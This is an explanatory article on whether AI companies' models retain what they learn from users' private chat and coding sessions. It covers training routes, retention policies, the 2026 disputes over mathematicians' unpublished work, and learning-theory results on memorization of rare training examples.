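# Can an AI model learn from private user sessions without retaining what it learned from?

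## How user sessions enter training, and what "not retained" can mean

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on large language models, which are computer programs that predict text. All three companies use some of their users' sessions to improve later models. A session is one user's conversation or coding run with an AI system, including the model's replies and any files the user uploads.

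The companies say or imply that a model learns general skills from these sessions without retaining their content. Anthropic's help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that models "identify general patterns in text", that they "do not store text like a database", and that a finished model has no access to its training data.

How much comfort that offers depends on what a session contains. Take a mathematician who has found the key step of a proof, a change of variables that makes a stubborn inequality easy, and has told nobody. The mathematician types the argument into a chatbot, asks it to check the algebra, and leaves the training setting on. The worry is that next year's model will hand the step to a rival. (Researchers' private chats became a matter of public dispute in 2026, in one case over work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.)

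### Weights, logs and memory files

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. Given some text, the model uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step the training software feeds in a batch of text and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted it:

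$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the $t$-th token. The software then shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch. The update is $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

Anthropic is right that there is no database storing the mathematician's chat. But the change in the weights is a function of the chat, and the formula does not separate technique from content. Unusual content has more effect, because each training step pushes up the model's raw score for the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token predicted at 99% gets a push of 0.01, and one predicted at 1% gets 0.99. Stock phrases like "let f be a smooth function" therefore produce very small pushes, while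 the surprising change of variables produces the largest in the message. Whether any trace of it survives the many later steps is an empirical question.

Chatting does not by itself trigger any of this. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, distinguish between what a model learned in training, its context (the text it is given in the current interaction), and what the application saves for later. Within a conversation, the application typically sends the earlier messages along with each new one. Across conversations, it may keep notes, such as that a user cannot eat gluten, and add them to the context when the user asks about restaurants. These "memory" files are kept in ordinary searchable storage, where deletion at least has a clear meaning. The company's logs of past sessions are another ordinary data store.

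The distinction matters when someone claims that a model remembered a session. If the chatbot mentions the change of variables to the same mathematician a week later, a memory file is the likely explanation, and the episode is no evidence about the weights. A memory file is a much less likely explanation if a newly trained model mentions it to a stranger.

### Routes from a session into a model

The most direct way to use a session is to train the model to imitate a good reply to what the user wrote. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes human reviewers who read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Engineers often compute the loss only on the reply, not on the user's words. The model can still learn what the user wrote, because the reply may repeat it. For example, a good reply to someone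 who wants their algebra checked will restate the argument and work through it.

Ratings are a less direct route into training. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate replies. They read a real user's prompt, sometimes a whole conversation, summarize what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of replies. The standard use for such ratings is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply and outputs a score $r$. Where reviewers preferred reply $a$ to reply $b$, training lowers $-\log \sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The company then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. This can pass very little of the session to the chatbot, since one verdict on a pair of replies is a single bit. However, the reward model has trained on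 the full text, a contractor has read it, and the company can reuse the prompt as practice material for the chatbot.

Reinforcement learning turns a session into a task. A coding session suits this well because the company can restore the files as they stood, set the user's request as the goal, let the model try many times, and strengthen whatever led to attempts that pass the software tests. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions a separate setting that allows training on "full environments" in Codex, its coding agent, which is what this method needs. In mathematics, the task could be the statement of the lemma, with the user's proof as the answer key. A model might then find the change of variables in one attempt out of a thousand, earn the reward, and come to use it routinely, without having trained on any of the session's text. The session might also have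 supplied only the question, with the model making the discovery itself, and an outsider could not tell these two cases apart.

A company can also have a model write synthetic data from sessions, such as an exercise with a worked solution, and train on that instead. This removes the user's name and wording, but a good exercise would still teach the change of variables.

Finally, sessions can steer research through aggregate statistics. Anthropic's *Consumers*, an index of help pages, lists a tool called Clio for analyzing usage patterns, and Google processes users' chats into anonymized data to improve its services, whatever their activity settings. Suppose a count shows 40,000 sessions on differential equations in a month, many of which ended badly, and the company responds by buying more training material on the subject. The mathematician's session added one to that count. Of all the routes,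 this one comes closest to making "keep the method, discard the data" true by design.

### What companies train on, and how long they keep it

As of June 2026, OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations and Codex tasks from individual accounts unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. Paying for a subscription does not change this default. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) found in *Position*, a paper on privacy risks in language models, that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had the same default as free users.

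Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly submitted them. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it began asking all consumers to allow or refuse training, and existing users had to choose by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a choice, but Mireshghallah and Li classify it as an opt-out system, like those of the other large providers.

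Google long tied training to chat history. As of July 2026, Google switched on a setting named Keep Activity by default for adults. It both saved chats and made them available for training, so users could not keep their history while refusing training. McNeal (2026) reported on November 17, in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, that new settings will separate the two, with training off by default. This would reverse Google's earlier default if it also applies to existing accounts.

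Business customers get different terms. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API (the interface through which other software calls its models) unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services. According to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), Google does not train without permission on data from organizations that use qualifying editions of Workspace, its office suite. So a company may be able to train on a proof that the mathematician types into a personal account, but not on the same proof typed into a university's account.

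If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a ChatGPT reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. As of August 2026, a click also lets Anthropic store the whole conversation and possibly train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback.

Safety review is another exception. When Anthropic's systems flag a conversation, the company may use it, regardless of the user's training setting, to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage rules. Google also uses chats to protect itself and the public, with help from human reviewers, even when Keep Activity is off.

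Log retention periods vary a good deal. The table gives consumer terms as of mid-2026. The Anthropic column comes mainly from the company's *How long do you store my data?*

| Kind of data | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chats available for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Chats the user deletes | Gone from back-end storage within 30 days | Deletion starts at once, except for chats that reviewers have read |
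| Feedback, with the conversation | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Chats under review | If flagged, up to 2 years for the text and 7 for the safety scores | Up to 3 years if a human reviewed them |

Google kept chats for 72 hours when Keep Activity was off; under the new settings, it will keep them for about two months when history is off. Mireshghallah and Li report that OpenAI's standard is to keep chats for 30 days after deletion, but a federal court order of May 2025 overrode this by requiring the company to preserve even deleted chats. Business data is also kept for a time. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with listed exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, for safety work, on every platform that offers them.

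The companies also alter the text before using it. Anthropic cuts the link between a chat and the user's ID and filters sensitive data. OpenAI runs conversations through a model named Privacy Filter before contractors see them, but acknowledges that the filter can miss things. Cox found that reviewers sometimes see a summary of the user's memories, including where the person may live. These measures are forms of de-identification, which removes names and other identifiers from a text and leaves the rest. Because a lemma is not an identifier, even a flawless filter would remove the mathematician's name but leave the proof intact.

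### Five senses of "not retained"

The plainest meaning of "not retained" is that the company deletes its logs. Nobody can then steal, subpoena or browse them, but deleting them doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic says explicitly that when a user withdraws permission, the data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already in progress. A mathematician who deletes a chat after that point removes it from their history but doesn't change the model.

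A company might instead mean that nobody can get the model to output the text, which is called extraction. A common test gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues word for word. If it does, the model has usually memorized something, meaning that its weights store information specific to particular training examples, beyond what the rest of the data would have taught it. A model can complete "for every epsilon greater than" with "zero" without memorization in this sense, because it could learn the phrase from many other examples. Resistance to extraction gives the mathematician little protection, because the model may be unable to recite the message and still explain the change of variables, in different notation, to anyone who asks about the inequality.

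In a stricter sense, "not retained" means that nobody can detect that the session was in the training data. Membership inference is a statistical test for whether a model was trained on a given text. A simple version compares the model's loss on the text with the loss of similar models that never saw it. An unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training set. This test can work even when the text can't be extracted from the model. If training raised the probability of the mathematician's exact message from $10^{-300}$ to $10^{-297}$, a good test might detect the thousandfold increase, but the model would still have essentially no chance of producing the message. However, the test depends on the text's wording. If the company trained on a synthetic exercise instead of the chat, the original message might leave no detectable trace even though the model had learned the whole idea.

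A still stricter claim is that the session had no influence on the model. Influence is the difference between the trained model and the model that would have resulted without the session or anything the company made from it, including ratings, tasks and exercises. If the influence is zero, the session added nothing that anyone could extract or detect, and if the model passes the idea on, the session is not the cause.

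The mathematician's real concern is that no other user should get the key step from the model because of this session. This is hard to check, since a capable model may find the change of variables unaided, or another mathematician may have typed it in. There is also no fixed string to search for. Settling the matter properly would require a comparison with a model trained without the session, which ordinarily nobody has built.

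### Why zero influence is too much to promise

A company cannot claim both that its model learned something from a session and that the session had no influence on the model. Training involves random choices, so let $A(D)$ be the probability distribution over models that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$. Zero influence for a session $s$ means that $A(D)$ equals $A(D \setminus \{s\})$, the distribution produced by training on everything except $s$. Models from the two distributions then have the same expected score on every test. If the model had learned even a very general habit from $s$, such as checking the boundary cases of an inequality, the expected scores would differ on some test.

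A company also cannot literally learn from all the sessions together and from none in particular. Suppose that removing any one session never changed the model, whatever else was in the pool. Then removing a million sessions one at a time would leave the same model as training on all of them, so the model would have learned nothing from them. Duplicates are a partial exception. If two users typed in the same trick, removing either session may make no difference, because the other still supplies it. This exception doesn't cover an unpublished idea that occurs in a single session.

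A model can learn from sessions even if each one has only a small influence. Suppose the million sessions together raise the model's score on a mathematics exam by five points. Removing them one by one would eventually lose all five points, so each removal would lower the score by an average of five millionths of a point. A company can therefore learn a lot from what many sessions have in common while promising that no single session changes the outcome by more than a tiny amount. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit of roughly this kind. The company can also leave influence unlimited and promise only that nobody will extract the text, or that nobody will detect it, or that nobody will receive the idea. All of these promises are compatible with learning from sessions, but they would protect the mathematician to very different degrees. Even a tight limit on each session protects an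 idea less if it comes up in many sessions. If the mathematician works on the proof with the chatbot in thirty sessions over a semester, their combined influence could be thirty times the limit for one.

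## The 2026 disputes over researchers' private chats

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, spent almost a year working on the equations of fluid flow with help from Claude and Codex. He and his collaborator, Levent Alpöge, put all their drafts into Codex. They published a major result late on September 7, 2026. The next morning, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the closely related Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Buckmaster had already asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on the drafts. Alpöge works for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so the question about data soon became mixed up with a quarrel between the two companies over credit.

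### Two efforts on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe an incompressible fluid with velocity $u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$, on which an outside force $f$ may act:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

With $\nu = 0$ they become the Euler equations. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without bound in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B state that blow-up never happens when $f$ is zero, while versions C and D state that it can happen under some smooth force.

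Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups with rough forces, which the official problem does not allow. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the forces smooth. Progress was slow until August 15, when they obtained blow-up under a smooth force for the Euler equations. A week later they had verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

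OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, its staff heard rumors that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a list that includes Navier–Stokes, and they launched an effort on all the open ones. They gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents, which are copies of the model that use tools and message one another. They also set some easier problems, including one on which nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can blow up without any force.

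The team then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof of versions C and D on September 5, 88 hours after the first launch, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

On September 6, Buckmaster spoke twice with OpenAI staff, including the researcher Sébastien Bubeck. He asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. According to his statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, they told him that the model did not look up user data, but gave no answer when he asked again about training. Scientific American gives the same account. The staff's answer addressed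 what the model could read while it worked, not whether the sessions had been used to train its weights. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone of anything.

Much of the press coverage focused on a different part of these calls. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and that someone asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when he threatened to go public. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies ever asking to take Alpöge's name off his own work and has apologized for the career remark. No independent process has tested either account.

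### What "the last two months" covers

In its post of September 8, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It also said it could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models through training, though it thought this unlikely.

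OpenAI went further the next evening. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a statement to the *New York Times* in which the company ruled out any influence on the system, through training or otherwise, from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months". This is a claim of zero influence, the strictest kind of promise about user sessions, but it covers only what he typed in those two months. OpenAI gave the same wording to Australia's ABC. On September 11, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quoted the statement and asked about all the earlier work, and how the company could now categorically rule out something it previously could not.

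The two months before September 9 go back to about July 9 and include the August 15 breakthrough, the Lean check and the write-ups. If the statement is right, OpenAI's model did not learn the finished Euler proof from Buckmaster's prompts. But the project had been going for almost a year, so the statement doesn't cover most of it. In the earlier months the pair worked through the literature and strengthened a series of preliminary results. At some point before mid-August they also obtained a smooth-force blow-up for a simpler equation, which describes flow through a porous material. Buckmaster gives no date for that result, so it could have come before or after July 9. A draft that shows which approach is starting to work might be nearly as useful to a competitor as the finished proof.

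Read literally, the statement also does not cover Alpöge's own sessions or anything the pair may have typed into other OpenAI products. The spokesperson was answering a reporter in one sentence and probably did not intend every one of these gaps.

The two statements are compatible. OpenAI may have looked into the matter overnight and found that recent sessions could not have reached the model. The quoted statement doesn't explain the time limit. Preparing sessions for training takes time, and the limit would fit a cut-off in early July or an opt-out that Buckmaster made around then. If the pair had used a business account, which OpenAI excludes from training by default, the company could have denied influence for the whole year. The limit is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could not say the same about the earlier sessions, though the company may only have been answering a question about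 the breakthrough.

The dates of the model's training don't establish whether it learned from the private work. Training began on August 28, almost two weeks after the breakthrough, and continued during the effort, when the team switched its agents to a further-trained version. A new model may also inherit what an older one learned, either by starting from that model or by training on text it wrote. According to a September 13 newsletter article, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), no evidence proved that the private work had trained the model.

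### OpenAI's case for independence

OpenAI's strongest evidence is in the Euler results. Its agents proved blow-up without the force that Buckmaster and Alpöge used in their proof. Since $f = 0$ is a smooth force, unforced blow-up is in one respect the stronger result. When Buckmaster and Alpöge released their work, Buckmaster also mentioned a result they were holding back, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity. He said it suggested a path to unforced Euler, so they had apparently not yet proved blow-up in that case. Their drafts presumably did not contain OpenAI's Euler theorem, so the model cannot have copied it from them.

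The Navier–Stokes proof is less clearly independent. It uses a force, as the pair's work does, and Scientific American reports that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that the AI used. OpenAI says that the proofs "differ significantly", but the general strategy was the same. Buckmaster says that the word "forced" made him suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach, and he doubts that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. But the official problem lists the forced versions, and OpenAI says that it assigned all four versions to different groups, so some groups would have tried the forced approach anyway.

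Both teams also had the same published work to draw on. OpenAI's agents could read a cached copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing for years. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's paper and reports that the original was a page shorter and did not cite the two. OpenAI replaced it on the evening of September 8, Greenwich time. Omitting the citation was poor scholarship, but it does not show whether the agents found the idea in published papers, in the pair's drafts, or by themselves.

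TNW reports two more arguments from OpenAI's staff. Researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. Bubeck wrote that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. That would make it harder for OpenAI's staff to pick up an idea from the pair by word of mouth and put it into the prompts. OpenAI also says it offered to show the pair all its prompts and, later, the proof.

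The prompts matter because OpenAI's descriptions of the human role have varied. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says that this turned out to be untrue and that a whole team had been at work. OpenAI's post supports several details of his account, including the easier problems, the reassigned agents and the insights carried from group to group. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

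These arguments are mostly about what people and agents could see in September. They would count heavily against the suspicion that somebody opened the pair's files. They have little bearing on training, because a model that had learned a technique from earlier sessions could use it on a sealed computer, even if the prompt didn't mention the technique and nobody at OpenAI knew the model had learned it.

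OpenAI could also have learned of the work through rumors, without any user data. The company says that rumors set off its effort, and Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, thinks that rumors may be enough. He compares the case with computer security, where knowing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for an attacker's agents to find it. Similarly, a laboratory that hears that AI has solved a famous problem has more reason to expect a large effort to succeed. Willison estimates that the whole effort cost about $15 million, based on 300 billion output tokens at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same rate. A rumor that named the method would help more. Buckmaster says that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI, but he does not say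 what the information was.

Axios wrote in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that the dispute raises the question of whether AI companies are competing with their own customers. Joseph Perla, who runs a software company, told Axios that all the labs read users' chats and copy ideas every day, but he offers no evidence for this in the quoted remark.

### Thom's two questions

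Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had asked OpenAI much the same thing a month earlier. In algebra, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is "sofic" if shuffles of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as one likes. Whether every group is sofic was a well-known open problem. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten results by its model Astra, including the first group known not to be sofic.

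Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom and a Dresden colleague had spent months working on related mathematics in ChatGPT, including a matching problem in expanders, which are sparse but highly connected networks, and extensions of Thom's earlier work with Gábor Kun. After the announcement, Thom wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, to ask whether the conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof.

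The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Sellke's reply: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom had asked two questions, and "that" could refer to either or both. Thom now thinks the reply dealt only with direct access, and he calls it unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest.

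OpenAI's post on Navier–Stokes revived the exchange in September. If the company could not rule out training on Buckmaster and Alpöge's data, it is fair to ask how Sellke could rule it out for Thom. He may have had someone check Thom's account, or he may have meant only that no person or model had opened the chats. OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts when Notebookcheck reported on them on September 10.

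Thom had switched off the training setting on June 29, about a month before the announcement. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, so it would not have withdrawn his earlier ones. The kind of account he used determines whether those were eligible for training, and the date OpenAI collected Astra's training data determines whether any of them could have been included.

Thom's suspicion rests mainly on the choice of method. Most researchers in the area favored techniques from quantum games, and he was surprised that Astra took the same route as he and Kun had. But that route was already in their published papers. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge, OpenAI acknowledged that its result relied heavily on Thom and Kun's earlier work. A model with access to those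 papers could have taken the same route without access to the chats. The case that Astra drew on the chats would be stronger if its proof contained a step that Thom had worked out in ChatGPT and never published, but the reports do not identify one.

Thom does not claim to have proof. He wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, including the relevant data sets and the terms on which it used them. He also objects that removing his name from a chat would leave the mathematical idea in it. He considers it unethical for a company to improve a model with users' unpublished research, without their consent or proper credit, and then let the model compete with them to publish first.

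### Other ways for a draft to get out

An unpublished manuscript can also reach a model through the open web. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a note that one coauthor added to a mathematics paper. In January 2025, somebody put an unfinished version at a public address on the website of IHES, a French research institute, without this author's knowledge. As the author understands it, AI models took it in about 18 months later. In July 2026, a graduate student sent the author a 37-page document in which an AI system compared the draft with a short AI-written paper.

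That may not be evidence that a model had absorbed a private manuscript, although it looks like good evidence. The student had asked about the draft by name, and the AI system may have opened the file from the web, or the student may have supplied it. In either case, the text was in the context and need not have affected the weights. If the author had not found the public link, a private chat might have seemed the obvious explanation.

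OpenAI also has contractors read users' chats and rate ChatGPT's replies, in a program called Project Lily. According to documents that Cox obtained, its aims include making ChatGPT flatter users less and stopping it from presenting itself as human. This work is separate from the safety reviews that OpenAI had already announced. The contractors do not see usernames and are told to escalate tasks that contain personal information. In some of the prompts that Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, so they evidently did not expect a human reader. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

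Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, points out that nobody hacked anything and no access control failed. The size of the program and its use of real chats were new. Nothing in the leaked material suggests that a contractor passed on anybody's research, but it shows why the wording of a denial matters. OpenAI's statement that nobody accessed specific user data "in order to solve this problem" would still be true if a contractor had read one of Buckmaster's conversations in the spring to rate its tone. Brown's broader statement that nobody looked at the pair's prompts would then be false. However, the leaked documents concern ChatGPT, and the pair's drafts were in Codex.

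### What a resemblance can prove

The disputes over Buckmaster's and Thom's sessions both start from a resemblance. A researcher recognizes an unpublished approach in an AI company's result. How much the resemblance counts for depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Let $S$ be the resemblance and $L$ the hypothesis that the model got the idea from the researcher's sessions. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence,

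$$\frac{P(L \mid S)}{P(\text{not } L \mid S)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(S \mid L)}{P(S \mid \text{not } L)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of leakage was 1% beforehand and that leakage would produce such a resemblance 90% of the time. If published papers and rumors would have led the model to the same approach 50% of the time, the resemblance raises the probability of leakage to only about 1.8%. If the chance of the resemblance without leakage was 2%, the probability of leakage rises to about 31%. Most of the argument is therefore about how likely the resemblance was without leakage. Buckmaster and Thom think that chance is small because few others were working the way they were. The published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and of Thom and Kun, makes it larger. Experts in each field can make a rough estimate, but those who know the drafts best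 are also the people with a grievance.

Complaints are also subject to a selection effect, because nobody reports that a company's new theorem looks nothing like their private notes. If 5,000 mathematicians discuss unpublished work with a chatbot, and each has a one in a thousand chance of seeing something strikingly similar appear by coincidence, about five of them will see a match even if no chat ever influenced a model. Real leaks can also go unnoticed, since a leaked lemma may turn up in another field, in different notation, where nobody recognizes it. The number of complaints therefore can't be used to estimate how often leakage happens.

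If OpenAI's proof repeated a mistake from the pair's drafts, or used odd notation or an unnecessary lemma that appears in the drafts but nowhere in print, coincidence and shared reading would become poor explanations. That still would not show that the model had learned the detail in training, because a person could have passed it on or an agent could have opened a file. A proof without such details would not clear the company, since a model can learn a method without keeping its author's quirks.

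TNW lists the facts that would help most in the Navier–Stokes case: which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. The first two could settle the dispute quickly, because data that never entered training cannot have influenced the weights. The logs are less decisive. They might show that the agents reached the forced construction after hours of failed attempts, or that they proposed it in their first few messages. An early proposal would look suspicious, but a model that had learned from the published papers could also make one.

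Willison used to ask two questions about companies using his data to improve their models. One was whether a password-like key that slipped into a Codex session might later appear in a stranger's chat. Someone at OpenAI told him that the company works hard to prevent this "regurgitation", but would not describe how. The other was whether a competitor could ask the model about his business plans. He now also asks whether a partial solution to a Millennium Prize problem could help a later model solve the problem first for someone else, a risk that a filter for keys would not address.

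## Theory: when learning requires memorizing

More careful training can't always prevent leaks like the ones Willison worries about, because with some kinds of data a model can't learn only techniques. Learning theorists have proved that any training method that avoids memorizing such data also loses accuracy. The size of the loss depends mainly on how many of the problems are rare.

### Why rare cases need storing

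In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tries to explain why image and text classifiers often fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they get only 50–80% of new cases right. Standard theory treats such close fitting as a fault. Feldman attributes it to the long tail of real data, in which a few types of case are common and a great many are rare.

In his model, the learner (the training method) does not know how common each type is, and it cannot predict the answer for a type until it has seen an example. Among $n$ training examples, some types will appear exactly once. Storing the answer for such a type is useful if the type makes up about $1/n$ of all cases, because another case will probably appear soon, but it is a waste if the type is far rarer. The learner cannot tell from a single example whether the type is common enough, so to be accurate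 it has to store the answer in both situations.

Suppose a company trains on 100,000 sessions, each about one problem, and the model can solve a problem only if it has stored a session of the same type. The numbers are invented:

| Problems | Number of types | Share of all sessions | Expected training sessions per type | Types seen exactly once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 1,000 | 60% | 60 | Almost none |
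| Uncommon | 20,000 | 20% | 1 | About 7,400 |
| One-off | 2 billion | 20% | 0.00001 | About 20,000 |

A model that stores everything will solve about 73% of future problems. If it ignores the types it saw only once, it will solve about 65%. The whole difference comes from the 7,400 uncommon types, but to get it the model must also store 20,000 one-off sessions that will almost certainly never help anyone. The common problems have about 60 sessions of each type, so the company could delete any one session and lose nothing.

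Feldman's general result has the same form. For any learner $A$,

$$\text{error}(A) \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{(expected number of singletons } A \text{ gets wrong)}$$

where a singleton is an example whose type appears only once in the training data, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a type, given that it appeared once. In the table, $\tau_1$ is about $0.27/n$. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, in which the $i$-th most common type has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, a typical long tail. There $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and a learner that doesn't fit the singletons makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15%.

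He defines memorization as a training example's influence on a single answer: the probability that the model gives the example's recorded answer, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example. If a model would find the mathematician's change of variables 30% of the time without training on the session and 95% of the time after training on it, the memorization is 0.65.

The argument requires three conditions. First, many types must have a frequency near $1/n$; if every type is much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring singletons adds almost no error. Second, the rest of the data must not reveal the answer. Third, storing one case must help with others of its type. The second condition is less likely to hold for a strong model, because it can infer many answers itself.

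Some evidence suggests that the theory describes real training. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested it on standard image datasets. Removing the memorized examples from the training data made the models significantly less accurate. Many of these examples had a visually similar, equally unusual counterpart in the test set, which the model classified correctly only because it had trained on the memorized example. Memorizing rare cases may also help models with new problems that combine them, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025).

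### Why irrelevant details come along

Feldman's theorem concerns only answers. In principle, a model could store the change of variables and drop everything else in the session, such as the mathematician's notation or a coauthor's name. But *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which no accurate learner can drop all the irrelevant details.

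One of their tasks is a simplified version of text prediction. Each type has its own hidden string of random bits. A training example gives the type's number and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped. The model must predict the next bit of another excerpt from the same string. Because it may be asked about any position, it has to store the whole example, including the flipped bits, which it can't identify from only one example. If the strings are 10,000 bits long and a tenth of the bits are flipped, a model close to the best possible accuracy must store roughly 2,300 bits of information about the errors for each singleton.

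Something similar can happen in a coding session. Say a user reports a rare crash, and the session mentions a library version, a time zone, a client's name and an odd file path. Any of these might explain the crash. A single example isn't enough to determine which detail matters, so the safest way for a model to recognize the next case is to keep all of them.

A second session would help, because any detail that differs between the two is probably irrelevant. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves how fast the need for memorization falls as examples are added. If a learner has only one example of a type, and the example is described by $d$ numbers, it must memorize on the order of $d$ bits to be accurate. With $k$ examples, the requirement falls to about $d/k$ bits in two of the paper's tasks and to about $d/4^k$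 in another. In one of the tasks, it falls almost to zero after roughly $\sqrt{d}\log d$ examples, which is about 900 when $d$ is 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

None of these papers proves anything about ChatGPT or Claude. Feldman and colleagues argue that a language model is in effect a classifier, since it chooses the next token from a fixed list, and that natural text falls into clusters of similar passages, many of them rare. That makes it plausible that the theorems apply, but the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* calls it unclear how far they extend to typical data sets. Brown and colleagues assume that the types are independent of one another, whereas a language model can often use what it learned about one subject to answer questions about another. They also assume many singletons and a learner that gets close to the best possible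 accuracy, though a company can choose to accept lower accuracy.

That choice would mostly hurt users with unusual problems. In one of Feldman's examples, with 5,000 types, capping memorization at one half adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for a group that supplied 50,000 examples and about 3.5 points for a group that supplied 10,000. Such a cap would give the mathematician more privacy but probably a worse assistant.

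Proving that a model contains information does not show that anyone can extract it, and Brown and colleagues leave that question largely open. However, they trained simple classifiers and small neural networks on artificial data and recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits on average, just by querying the trained models.

### How much a model can hold

People often doubt that a model stores sessions because it is far smaller than its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Every string contains $64 \times \log_2 2048 = 704$ bits, and no string helps to predict another, so a model can predict a string only by storing it.

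A compression program can use the trained model to write a string $x$ in $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives $x$. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored. For example, if $p(x) = 2^{-104}$, the string takes 104 bits instead of 704, so the model has stored 600 bits. Morris and colleagues added up these savings and enlarged the data set until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight).

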